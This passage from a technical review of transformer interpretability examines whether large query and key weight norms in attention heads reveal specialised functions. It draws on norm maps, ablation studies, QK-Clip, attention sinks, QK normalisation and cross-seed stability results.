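The pair makes mistakes as a detector of phrases like "it is". A verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, sometimes far back. The match depends on the two words and the distance between them, and apparently not on whether they belong together grammatically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would do better or whether layer 1 is too early for a more precise detector.

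k:485 responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Its interaction with q:308 makes verbs attend to the first word of phrases such as "there is" and "here are". It overlaps in function with k:218 but gives less attention to "it". In the phrase "make it probable", for example, the k:218 interaction picks out "it" and the k:485 interaction misses it.

The two key components also share most of their associated value components. The four value components most likely to be important together with either key component are v:744, v:180, v:946 and v:649, while v:448 is associated only with k:485. The value components have weight in many heads, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that more than one head may carry the information. But if the attention arises almost entirely in L1H3 and L1H5, only the weights in those two heads can carry the information for this behaviour.

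The researchers don't report an ablation aimed at this behaviour. Their test on query components measured average attention over all tokens, so a component that matters on only a few tokens would barely change the result. For example, if q:308 moved half of L1H3's attention on 1% of tokens, the average would change by only 0.005.

### How well the norms matched the functions

| | Previous token | Boundaries | Verbs with "it" or "there" |
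|---|---|---|---|
| Components | q:316, k:329 | q:316, k:119 | q:308, k:218, k:485 |
| Norm map | Both largest in L1H1, substantial in other heads | q:316 as for previous token; k:119 not described separately | q:308 largest in L1H3, then L1H5, negligible elsewhere |
| Interaction strengths | High at short distances in L1H1 and other heads | Present in almost every head, at different distances | Highest in L1H3, then L1H5 |
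| Ablation | q:316 removed; the pair's term also removed on individual prompts | None for this pair | None for these pairs |

In this layer, the norm of q:308 correctly indicated where a narrow function takes place. This agreement is partly guaranteed, because a component with a negligible norm in four heads can't interact strongly in them. But the norm did not guarantee that q:308 would match any key component in L1H3.

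For previous-token attention, the largest norms correctly identified the strongest head but understated how widely the function is spread across the layer's heads. Assigning q:316 only to the head where its norm is largest would have missed the other heads that depend on it to attend to recent tokens.

A head can contain most of a component without specialising in that component's function. L1H3 contains most of q:308, but it also seems to take part in previous-token attention and to attend to some boundary tokens.

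These conclusions come from 4 of the 720 possible pairs. The researchers chose these 4 partly because their components were large or their interactions stood out. The choice of examples affects the impression of the layer. Goodfire's summary of the paper describes only the previous-token and boundary behaviours, which both span several heads. It doesn't mention q:308, the only component in these examples whose norm lies mostly in a single head.

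## Uneven norms that arise from position, depth and training

In layer 1, the two largest components both had their largest norm in the head with the strongest previous-token attention. But a head can also have large query and key weights because of its layer, its use of position, the training algorithm or its random starting weights. Some of these causes are alternatives to specialisation, while others are part of how a specialised head works.

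### Depth

Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the norms of the QK and OV matrices in each layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The QK norm is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the OV norm gradually rises. A ranking of all 144 heads by QK norm would therefore place many near the top simply because they are in early layers.

Depth, as well as specialisation, could explain a head's place in a ranking like this, but it can't explain differences between heads in the same layer, so it doesn't affect norm shares within layer 1. Dividing each norm by its layer's average allows comparisons between heads in different layers. By this measure, a head with a norm of 12 in a layer that averages 10 is less unusual than a head with a norm of 6 in a layer that averages 3.

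The reason for the trend is unclear. GPT-2 multiplies each dimension by a learned gain before the query and key weights act on it, so larger gains in later layers could make up for smaller weights. The trend may also reflect what the heads do. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that several early heads attend mainly to the current token, a sharp pattern that may need large scores. If so, correcting for depth would hide a real similarity among early heads.

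The trend may also affect other measures, such as the ratio that Elhage and colleagues use to measure composition between heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated this ratio and took the 20 highest values for each of three types of link. These links involved 16 heads with known roles in a test task and 30 without, many of them in early layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that the large changes in norm between layers are one reason the ratio is hard to use, even though it divides by the norms of both matrices.

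### Dominant directions in early heads

A head's QK norm can be large because many matching directions are moderately strong or because a few are very strong. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished analysis on a personal website, compares the two cases in GPT-2. It calculates the squared singular values λ of each head's QK matrix and then the participation ratio,

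(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio, which gives the effective number of heads, can also be applied to directions within one head. Suppose one of a head's 64 squared singular values is 50 and the other 63 are each 1. These values sum to 113, so the strongest direction has 44% of the squared norm. The sum of their squares is 2,563, so the participation ratio is 113² / 2,563, or about 5.

λ is largest in the earliest layers, reaching about 50 in some layer 0 heads. In L1H0 of GPT-2, a few directions have much larger values than the rest. Most other heads have participation ratios close to those of random matrices, and the larger models in the comparison have lower ratios.

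The norms that Yamagiwa and colleagues measured support the finding that early heads are large, but they don't show whether a few directions dominate. The website mistakenly refers to layer 18 of a 12-layer model. It also equates the squared norm with Σλ², although by its own definition of λ the squared norm is Σλ.

A few dominant directions are compatible with specialisation, since a head that makes one kind of match may need only a few. But the spectrum doesn't show what the head matches, because singular values don't depend on which directions in the residual stream are involved. For the same reason, a head whose spectrum looks like that of a random matrix may still have learned something, since training could have tuned all of its directions.

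Plots of Llama 2's query weights on another personal website show "loud" and "quiet" heads, with the strongest contrast in the first two layers. The plots are useful for spotting uneven norms, but they include no test of what the loud heads do.

The differences between heads develop during training. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, from the same unfinished series as the GPT-2 analysis, tracks the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B across about 154 checkpoints. Early-layer heads develop large QK weights sooner than later ones. Within a layer, the spread between heads widens over roughly the first 20,000 steps and then changes slowly. The analysis describes this as consistent with specialisation, but it would also fit heads that learn similar functions at different speeds, because some heads stay near their starting values for much of training and then change quickly.

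### Rotation frequencies and positional heads

Position affects how a head's norm is distributed among the pairs of dimensions that RoPE rotates. With 128 dimensions and the commonly used base of 10,000, pair p rotates by

ω_p = 10,000^(−p/64)

radians per token, where p runs from 0 to 63. (Some software pairs neighbouring dimensions, while other software pairs dimension 0 with 64, 1 with 65 and so on, so one needs to check the layout before computing norms for each pair.)

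If a pair's contribution to the score peaks at the previous token, it falls by a fraction 1 − cos ω_p one token further away:

| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn | Fall one token from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 46% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 0.005% |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.00005% |

For slices of the same length, pair 0 separates the previous token from its neighbours 92 times as strongly as pair 16 does. The query and key slices in pair 16 would both have to be 9.6 times as long to match it. A previous-token head can therefore work with much smaller weights if it uses the fast pairs.

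Singling out the previous token takes more than one fast pair, because each pair's contribution repeats with distance. Pair 0 almost completes a turn in six tokens, so a token seven positions back gets 96% of the contribution that the previous token gets. Pair 1 rotates by 0.87 radians per token and gives the token seven back only 46% of its peak contribution. With more pairs rotating at different rates, the previous token is the only one at which they all peak.

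In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero and colleagues (2024) found that the purely positional heads in Google's Gemma 7B rely mostly on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. These heads include a previous-token head in the first layer and a head in the last layer that attends to the current token. They report that heavy use of the fastest pairs was a remarkably consistent way to identify such heads. They also prove that RoPE allows positional attention to be as sharp as one likes.

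Here the norm is uneven across frequencies rather than across heads, and this unevenness is a form of specialisation. Two heads with the same total norm can differ greatly if one has its weight in pairs 0 to 10 and the other in pairs 50 to 60. The slow pairs barely change over a short text, so they suit matches that should work at many distances, such as matching a verb with an "it" much earlier in the text.

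The product of the query and key slice lengths in each pair would measure how much a head uses each frequency, and rescaling does not change it. One could calculate this product for q:316 and k:329 in every head from the released decomposition. If specialised use of position explains why both are largest in L1H1, their weight in that head should lie mainly in the fast pairs.

### Scores that keep growing

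Training can enlarge a head's weights far beyond the size required to produce its attention pattern. With ordinary gradient descent, the weights would grow more and more slowly once one token had nearly all of the head's attention, because raising that token's score further would barely change the output. Muon, an optimiser that many recent language models use, instead rescales each update to a matrix so that all its singular values are about equal. Even a very weak gradient can therefore produce a full-sized step, and if the gradient's direction stays the same, the scores keep rising.

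*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, reports that this problem is more common with Muon than with AdamW. In a test run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the highest attention score soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually lead to sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes to a failed training run.

Weight decay limits how large the singular values can grow in principle, but the limit is very high. In the version of Muon that the report describes, each update has singular values of about 0.2√n, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix. With decay λ, the singular values of the weights cannot grow beyond 0.2√n / λ, which is about 55 for a 768 × 768 matrix with a decay of 0.1. Query and key matrices with singular values this large could produce scores of around 200,000 for vectors normalised by RMSNorm.

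### How QK-Clip rescales individual heads

Moonshot AI's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after each training step. For every head h, it takes the highest score S_h in the current batch and compares it with a threshold τ, which was 100 for Kimi K2. It then calculates

γ_h = min(1, τ / S_h)

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ_h each. If the highest score is 400, γ_h is 0.25, both sets of weights halve, and the same query and key would now score 100. If the highest score is below 100, the weights don't change.

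An earlier, simpler version shrank every head by a factor based on the highest score in the whole model. The developers switched to a separate factor for each head because only "a small subset of heads" had exploding scores.

Kimi K2 needs a more complicated rule because its heads share part of their keys. Each head has its own weights for the parts of the query and key that don't use RoPE, and QK-Clip multiplies both sets by √γ_h. For the parts that use RoPE, each head has its own query weights, but all heads in a layer share the same key. Shrinking that key would affect every head, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the head's RoPE query weights by the full γ_h. In a clipped head, the RoPE query weights therefore shrink more than the non-RoPE query and key weights, for a reason unrelated to the head's function.

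During Kimi K2's training, the highest attention score rose quickly to the clipping threshold of 100, stayed there until about 30% of the way through, then fell to a stable range below it. The loss showed no spikes. So some heads needed clipping only temporarily, and the model could learn without its scores growing past the threshold.

QK-Clip can remove much of the unevenness in a layer's norms. Suppose one of six heads has query and key weights twice as large as the others', and all six are equally well aligned. If the highest score in each of the other heads is 100, the highest in this one is 400, and it holds 44% of the layer's squared query norm. After clipping, its share is 17%, equal to the others'. Its attention becomes less sharp, but it still prefers the same tokens. The relative order of norms can therefore change greatly with the training method, even among heads that attend to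 the same things.

### Large scores in attention sinks

A head with a high score may do very little. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Between 26 and 28 of its 784 heads, or about 3%, score above 100, and the highest score is about 4,800. These heads are attention sinks, which send much of their attention to a default token, such as the first one in the text.

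Query and key biases drive these scores. A bias is a fixed vector that the model adds to every token's query or key after multiplying by the weights. A head's queries and keys can therefore contain very large values even if its weight matrices are not large, and a map of the norms of W_Q and W_K would miss the values that come from biases.

Scores can also change substantially while weight norms stay almost the same. In the experiments, further training raised the highest scores in the largest heads by up to 13–20% but changed the norms of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%. Such a small change in the norms is very unlikely to explain the growth, so the cause was probably a change in the direction of the weights, in the biases or in the vectors entering the layer.

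The paper regards these heads as large by design and argues against clipping them at 100. A sink can be useful because it lets a head stay inactive until it finds a match. But the sink's large score reflects this inactive state and doesn't identify the match, so a sink head's size is at most indirect evidence of a specialised function.

### Query-key normalisation

Another way to stop scores from growing changes what a weight norm means. Query-key normalisation divides each head's query by its root mean square, and does the same to each key. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) gives the formula for a head with d_h dimensions:

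q → q / √((1/d_h) Σ q_c² + ε)

The sum runs over the entries q_c of the query, and ε = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. A query of (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). If the head's query weights were ten times as large, the query would be (30, 40), but normalisation would still give (0.85, 1.13).

When a model normalises its queries and keys, the overall size of a head's query or key weights has no effect on its attention, apart from a tiny one due to ε. With 128 dimensions, every normalised query and key has a length of √128, so the scores must lie between −11.3 and 11.3. Many models also multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains. These determine how large the scores can be and can raise the limit above 11.3, so a comparison of heads has to include them.

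*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that in a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon, the highest scores in each layer stayed moderate with RMSNorm applied to the queries and keys. Kimi K2 could not use this method because its form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is generating text.

In a normalised model, a head's share of the norm depends mostly on its training history. Scaling all of a head's query weights up or down together doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. Small steps at right angles slightly increase the norm, and weight decay reduces it. A head can therefore have large weights because it received large or frequent updates, regardless of its function.

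Relative sizes within the head still matter, because a component that contributes a vector ten times as long as another's to the same query largely determines the direction of the normalised query. The division of a head's norm among its components or frequencies is therefore still informative, unlike the division of a layer's norm among its heads.

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* also describes a form of clipping based on vector lengths. It multiplies the length of the longest query by that of the longest key and divides by √d_h to get an upper limit on the scores. If this limit exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the queries and keys. Unlike QK-Clip, it can shrink heads whose large norms don't produce large scores. Suppose the longest query and key in a 128-dimensional head both have length 40, but the highest score is only 20 because they point in different directions. The upper limit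 is 141, so at a threshold of 100 this method would shrink the head and QK-Clip would not.

### Stability across training runs

A model's random starting weights could also determine which heads develop large query and key weight norms. One way to study this is to retrain the model with a different seed and see whether the same heads develop large norms.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 model designs. They trained 50 copies of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 copies of each with 12 layers. To measure a head's stability, they

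1. recorded its attention weights on a fixed set of prompts;
2. compared them with those of every head in the same layer of another copy, using cosine similarity;
3. kept the similarity of the best match, averaged over the prompts;
4. repeated this for the other copies and took the average.

A head can match any head in the same layer of another copy, so it still counts as stable if its role moves from L1H1 to L1H4.

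Stability was highest in early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In one 8-layer model, it was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models.

These values need a baseline, because any two heads' attention patterns will be somewhat similar automatically. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another to the first token. Both attend to the first token at position 1, where it is the only token available, and at position 2, where it is also the previous token. They differ at every later position, so the cosine similarity of their patterns on a prompt of n tokens is 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and this effect could account for part of the fall.

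They also found that layers with a larger average query norm tended to be less stable. This compares layers, so it doesn't show that the head with the largest query norm in a layer is less stable than the layer's other heads. The first layers were among the most stable in these models, so they probably didn't have the largest query norms, which suggests that the depth trend in GPT-2 small isn't universal. The two results use different measures, though, since this one concerns W_Q alone and the GPT-2 small trend concerns the whole QK circuit.

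### What weight decay changes

Bali and colleagues suspected that uncontrolled weight growth made heads less stable, so they trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds decoupled weight decay. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models that had only attention layers. It made little difference in 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward layers. The models predicted text almost equally well with either optimiser.

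As a check, the researchers measured the size of the heads' outputs, which AdamW reduced. They take this as support for the idea that controlling norms improves stability. But head outputs also depend on the value and output weights, and weight decay affects every matrix in the model. The experiment therefore shows that decay can make heads more repeatable, but not that smaller query and key norms are the reason.

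Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model trained with weight decay, but it has four layers with feed-forward parts, and decay helped least in that kind of model. It is unknown whether another training run would again put the largest query and key components in one previous-token head. They ran the decomposition with five seeds, but these runs can't settle the question because all five used the same trained model.

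### Chance and function in a single model

Which head learns a function can depend on chance, even when the function is real. Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random weights. Suppose two heads can both learn the same useful match, and each has one query weight a and one key weight b for it. With ordinary gradient descent, a grows at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. If a and b both start at 0.01 in the first head and 0.02 in the second, they might reach 1 and 2 before the match is strong enough and growth stops. The second head then has 80% of the squared query norm for this match because its weights started slightly larger.

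With another seed, the first head might take the lead, or both heads might start equal and share the match evenly. The training loss could be equally low in all three cases. In the two cases where one head leads, removing the larger head would do much more damage than removing the smaller one. A pattern that appears in only one run can therefore be essential to the model from that run. Bali and colleagues found a weak tendency for unstable heads in later layers to matter more when removed.

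Repeated training runs can show whether to expect the same arrangement in the next model, but a head that recurs in every run may still do little. Attention to the first token, for example, could easily recur only because a head has nothing better to attend to. To test whether norm concentration recurs, one would match heads across runs by their attention, as Bali and colleagues do, and then compare the norm shares of the matched heads.

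## Testing whether high-norm heads are specialised

A head could develop a large norm in every training run and still have no single function. Showing that it is specialised takes evidence of four things:

1. Selective behaviour: the head responds strongly to one kind of text and weakly to others.
2. Necessity: removing the head damages one function much more than it damages the rest.
3. Sufficiency: changing only this head's output is enough to change the result.
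4. Absence elsewhere: no other head carries out the same function.

A large query or key norm establishes none of these, although it can suggest which head to test first.

Selective behaviour is the easiest sign of specialisation to measure and the easiest to overestimate, because a head may behave differently on text outside the test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measures selectivity by dividing a head's attention to the target position by its attention to a typical other position. In a small model that has to repeat a codeword from earlier in the text, one head gives the codeword 0.268 of its attention and a typical other position about 0.003. Xu reports the ratio as 95.

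### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, give formulas for necessity and sufficiency. They studied how language models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". One sentence in each pair is the base and the other is the source. To calculate the agreement gap G, they divide the probability of the base's verb by the probability of the source's verb, take the logarithm and average over many pairs. In Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers of eight heads, G is 3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. Then

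Necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

Sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

G_ablated is the gap on base sentences after the researchers replace a head's output with its average. G_swapped is the same gap when they instead use the head's output on the matching source sentence.

Ablating L13H7, one of 128 heads, lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. Swapping its output lowers the gap to −1.25, which means the model now prefers the wrong verb on average. The head's sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 1.25) / 6.96, or 68%.

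Setting a head's output to zero can give a different result from setting it to its average. Suppose a head writes 10 after singular subjects and 12 after plural ones, and later layers work normally with any value near 11. Setting the output to the average, 11, removes only the difference between singular and plural. Setting it to 0 also gives the later layers a value far outside their usual range, which could damage functions unrelated to agreement.

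### When removing one head changes little

A low necessity doesn't prove that a head is uninvolved. Xu trained the codeword model, which has eight layers of 16 heads, on short stories with the codeword task mixed in. Four heads in layer 0 attend strongly to the codeword. Xu set their outputs to zero, first one at a time and then together:

| Heads removed from layer 0 | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
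|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 1.715 |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 1.725 |
| All four of these | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four at once causes a drop of 69.2 points. Someone who tested only L0H3 would conclude that it hardly matters. As a group, the four heads are specialised. Removing them ruins performance on the codeword task but raises the loss on ordinary text only slightly more than removing four other heads does.

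The gap between 36.6 and 69.2 could be due to redundancy, where the remaining heads compensate for a missing one. It could also arise because partial damage doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct codeword would score 1 below its nearest rival without the four heads, and each head adds 1 to the correct codeword's score. The correct codeword then leads by 3 with all four heads, by 2 with three and by 1 with two. Accuracy is perfect in all three cases, even though no head has compensated for another.

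Measuring the lead itself distinguishes the two explanations. If removing any one head lowers the lead by 1 and removing all four lowers it by 4, the heads' contributions add up. If removing one lowers the lead by only 0.2, the others have compensated for most of the loss.

### Attention superposition

A layer can also perform more functions than it has heads, which is called attention superposition. Some functions then use a combination of heads, and each head contributes to several functions.

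For example, suppose heads A and B help a model complete "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps". A head copies the same information from "keep" whichever later word attends to it, so a single head attending to "keep" would favour the same completion after "in", "at" and "under". Suppose that when attending to "keep", head A adds 4 to the score of "mind", −4 to "bay" and 2 to "wraps", while head B adds −4, 4 and 2 respectively. Otherwise, each head adds nothing.

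| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| at | B | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| under | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Two heads now carry out three functions. Completing "keep under wraps" takes both heads, because after "under", A alone would favour "mind" and B alone would favour "bay". These unwanted effects cancel only when both heads attend.

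A query component that responds to "in" would lie entirely in A, while one that responds to "under" could be split evenly between the heads. But the even split would look the same if A and B were duplicates that each favoured "wraps" on their own, so norms can't distinguish superposition from redundancy. Removing the heads separately and together can:

| How the function is arranged | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
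|---|---|---|---|
| A carries it out alone | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Either head is enough | Works | Works | Fails |
| It needs both heads | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Real results are rarely this clean. A head with several unrelated functions would also produce the result in the first row for each of them, so other functions need to be tested before the head can be called specialised. A function that depends on both heads is a case of superposition only if the heads also serve other functions.

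### Whether heads are the right units

Early evidence for treating heads as units came from pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a trained model. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2019, Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues found that transformers could lose attention heads with only minor harm to performance. Voita and colleagues chose the heads with learned random gates, while Michel and colleagues gave each head an importance score.

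Voita and colleagues subtitled their paper "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". Pruning results fit this description, but they would also fit a model with many duplicate heads, as long as pruning left one head from each set of duplicates.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct support. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads of a two-layer, attention-only model by what they do. Some attend to the previous token, some attend to the current token, some perform induction, and the rest mostly help predict memorised sequences of tokens. Separately, they varied one head's weights around their trained values, kept all other weights fixed and measured how much the loss rose. They repeated this throughout training and plotted a curve for each head. Heads of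 the same type had similar curves, although the measurement used no information about where the heads attend.

Their results also show how hard it is to establish that other heads lack a function. Two induction heads in the second layer had almost the same value at the end of training, so a test on general text alone would have made them look like duplicates. When the researchers repeated the measurement on computer code, one head had a clearly higher value. Removing that head most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

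The main evidence against treating heads as units comes from Jermyn and colleagues, who trained 100,000 features to reproduce the output of an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information using a weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

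Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. A mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern, so it would probably fit somewhat better even if most functions belonged to single heads. The induction features also relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, so not every feature was spread widely.

Functions may also span layers. Training features on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together required about half as many active features as treating the layers separately. Comparing norm shares within one layer would miss any function shared across layers.

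A function can also take up only a small part of a head. L13H7 in Pythia-1B has 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in its value output accounts for its whole effect on agreement. That direction has a necessity and sufficiency of about 71%, and the other 255 dimensions have almost no effect, so most of the head's weights could serve other functions.

### Finding specialised heads from their activations

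Xu developed a three-step method that finds heads from their activations, meaning the vectors they produce on text, instead of from their weights.

The first step collects a head's outputs at the same position in many examples and places them in the rows of a matrix. If the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values and pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, the measure is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

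This is e to the entropy, although Xu calls it the participation ratio (PR). It is 1 when all the outputs lie along one direction and higher when they vary in many directions. As the codeword model trained, PR rose from below 3 to more than 20 in the four important heads, whose outputs were nearly the same on every example at first and later depended on the codeword. To rank heads over a whole training run, Xu sums PR − 1 over the saved checkpoints, weighting each by the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens.

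The second step measures selectivity for six attention patterns, including attention to the previous token and induction. The third step removes the chosen heads, then separately the same number of random heads from the same layers, and finally all heads in those layers.

In a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design, removing the six heads that ranked highest in the first step reduced accuracy on an induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%, so the drop from removing the chosen heads was about 2.8 times as large (Xu's text gives about four times). Only three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of those lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered it by at most 1 point. The ranking thus identifies heads whose output varies with the text,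 but does not show which function they serve.

Xu also concludes that about 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models of different sizes. The count includes only the 30 highest-ranked heads out of 144, or 80 out of 384, depending on the model. Both limits are about 21% of the total, so the result could not have been higher, and the agreement between models may come largely from the cutoff.

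One of Xu's experiments shows why controls should come from the same layer. In a second copy of the codeword model, trained from a different random seed, the heads selected by the PR measure were in layers 6 and 7. Removing them lowered accuracy by 25 points, but removing the four layer 0 heads that mattered in the first copy lowered it by 28. Xu infers that both copies use those four heads. But the only random control in the second copy removed heads from layers 6 and 7, so removing any four heads from layer 0 might have lowered accuracy just as much.

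### Weight change and the effect of ablation

*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a weight measure with ablation. Its four models fill in missing cells in databases of linked tables. They have the same design and starting weights, but each was trained on artificial databases from a different generator.

In these models, one set of eight attention heads gathers information from the rows that refer to a given row, such as the orders that refer to a customer. Silencing all eight heads raised the loss by 0.127 in one copy of the model and changed it by at most 0.003 in the other three.

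The researchers then silenced the heads of the sensitive copy one at a time. Silencing head 0 raised the loss by about 0.032, which was 39.5% of the total increase from the separate tests, compared with 12.5% if all eight heads mattered equally. That total was therefore about 0.08, well below 0.127. If the tests used comparable text and settings, removing heads one at a time missed some of the damage, as it did in Xu's codeword model.

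The researchers also calculated a Gini coefficient for each copy to measure how evenly the weight changes from training were spread across the heads. The values were all between 0.016 and 0.020, including in the copy where one head mattered most. If one of eight heads had accounted for 39.5% of the weight change, the coefficient would have been at least 0.27. The weight changes therefore did not reflect the specialisation that ablation revealed.

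However, a head's weights can change while their norm stays the same. Weights that go from (3, 4) to (4, 3) change by about 1.4, but their norm is still 5. The experiment also had only one training run per generator. It gives reason for caution about using weight statistics to find specialised heads, but it doesn't test whether query or key norms would have singled out head 0.

### Selecting heads by query-key norm

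Yang and colleagues come closer to testing norms. In the main version of their method, half of a model's heads attend to the full text, while the other half attend only to the start and the latest 256 tokens, as in their passkey test. They choose the full-access heads by ranking the heads within each layer, using only the frozen query and key weights. Besides effective rank, they tried three measures of a head's QK circuit: its Frobenius norm, its largest singular value and its stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value).

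They tested each ranking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks that involve long texts:

| How heads keep full access | Average score |
|---|---|
| All heads keep it | 48.65 |
| Lowest effective rank | 47.55 |
| Frobenius norm | 40.05 |
| Largest singular value | 39.59 |
| Stable rank | 32.46 |
| Random choice | 30.89 |
| Highest effective rank | 23.31 |

Choosing heads by norm closes about half the gap between a random choice and the full model, so the norm is informative. Choosing them by effective rank closes 94% of the gap. Stable rank barely beats a random choice, even though, like effective rank, it measures how concentrated a head's singular values are. Small differences in the formula can therefore matter a great deal.

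The norm's results also depend on the task. It scores 64.2 on LongBench's synthetic tasks, close to effective rank's 65.0. On questions about a single document, it scores 33.6, while effective rank scores 46.5.

These scores measure how much a head needs distant text, which is different from how specialised it is. A previous-token head could be essential to the model and still lose nothing when limited to the latest 256 tokens. If such heads often have large QK norms, a ranking by norm would give them full access they don't need, which could explain part of the ranking's lower score.

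The experiment also restricts many heads at once, so it doesn't measure each head's effect separately. To relate norm to necessity directly, researchers could remove the heads of an open model one at a time, measure the damage and calculate the rank correlation between damage and QK norm within each layer. They would also need to test pairs of heads, because redundancy would make some important heads look unimportant.

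### Attention patterns and head outputs

A head's attention pattern can be a misleading sign of whether the head is active. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 language models. One widely used method counts a head as inactive if it sends most of its attention to the first token. Another divides the average length of the head's output vectors by the average for all heads in the layer.

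The methods differ because of the value vectors. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 20. If the two vectors point the same way, the output has a length of about 2.1, nearly all of it from the token that received less attention. This head would look inactive from its attention pattern but not from its output.

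For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the researchers set the outputs of the supposedly inactive heads to zero. They then found what share of heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they identified inactive heads by attention to the first token, the average was 4.61%. With their other measures, it was 12.18%.

The second figure uses the best of 11 measures for each model, which gives it an advantage. Head outputs also often do better in comparisons with a single measure, but not always. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the relative length of the output identified 19.54% of heads as removable, while attention to the first token identified 1.46%. In Qwen2.5 14B, attention to the first token did slightly better than any other measure.

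A head that is inactive on one kind of text may be useful on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. Anyone testing a head with large query and key norms should therefore measure its output on several kinds of text. The researchers measured outputs before the output matrix, W_O, which can enlarge or shrink what the head adds to the residual stream.

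### Matching directions instead of sizes

Researchers can learn much more about a circuit from its weights when they compare directions as well as sizes. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already traced by running the model. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A mover head, L9H9, copies a name from the text, and four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 make it attend less to "John".

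Merullo and colleagues first calculated Elhage and colleagues' composition ratio for whole heads. Pairs of heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV circuit into 64 rank-one pieces and calculated the ratio for each piece. In the inhibition head L8H6, one piece's ratio with the mover head's QK circuit was 5 standard deviations above the average.

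The researchers tested the matches by editing the weights. The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", and it is about 0.7 in the intact model. When they kept only the piece of each inhibition head whose direction matched best, the score was 0.3, over 40% of the intact value, even though this piece was not the largest. When they kept only the piece with the largest singular value, the score was 0.04, so that piece contributed almost nothing to this function.

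These pieces come from OV circuits, so the result doesn't directly concern query and key norms. But it supports measures that compare directions, such as the interaction strengths that Bushnaq and colleagues calculated for pairs of query and key components.

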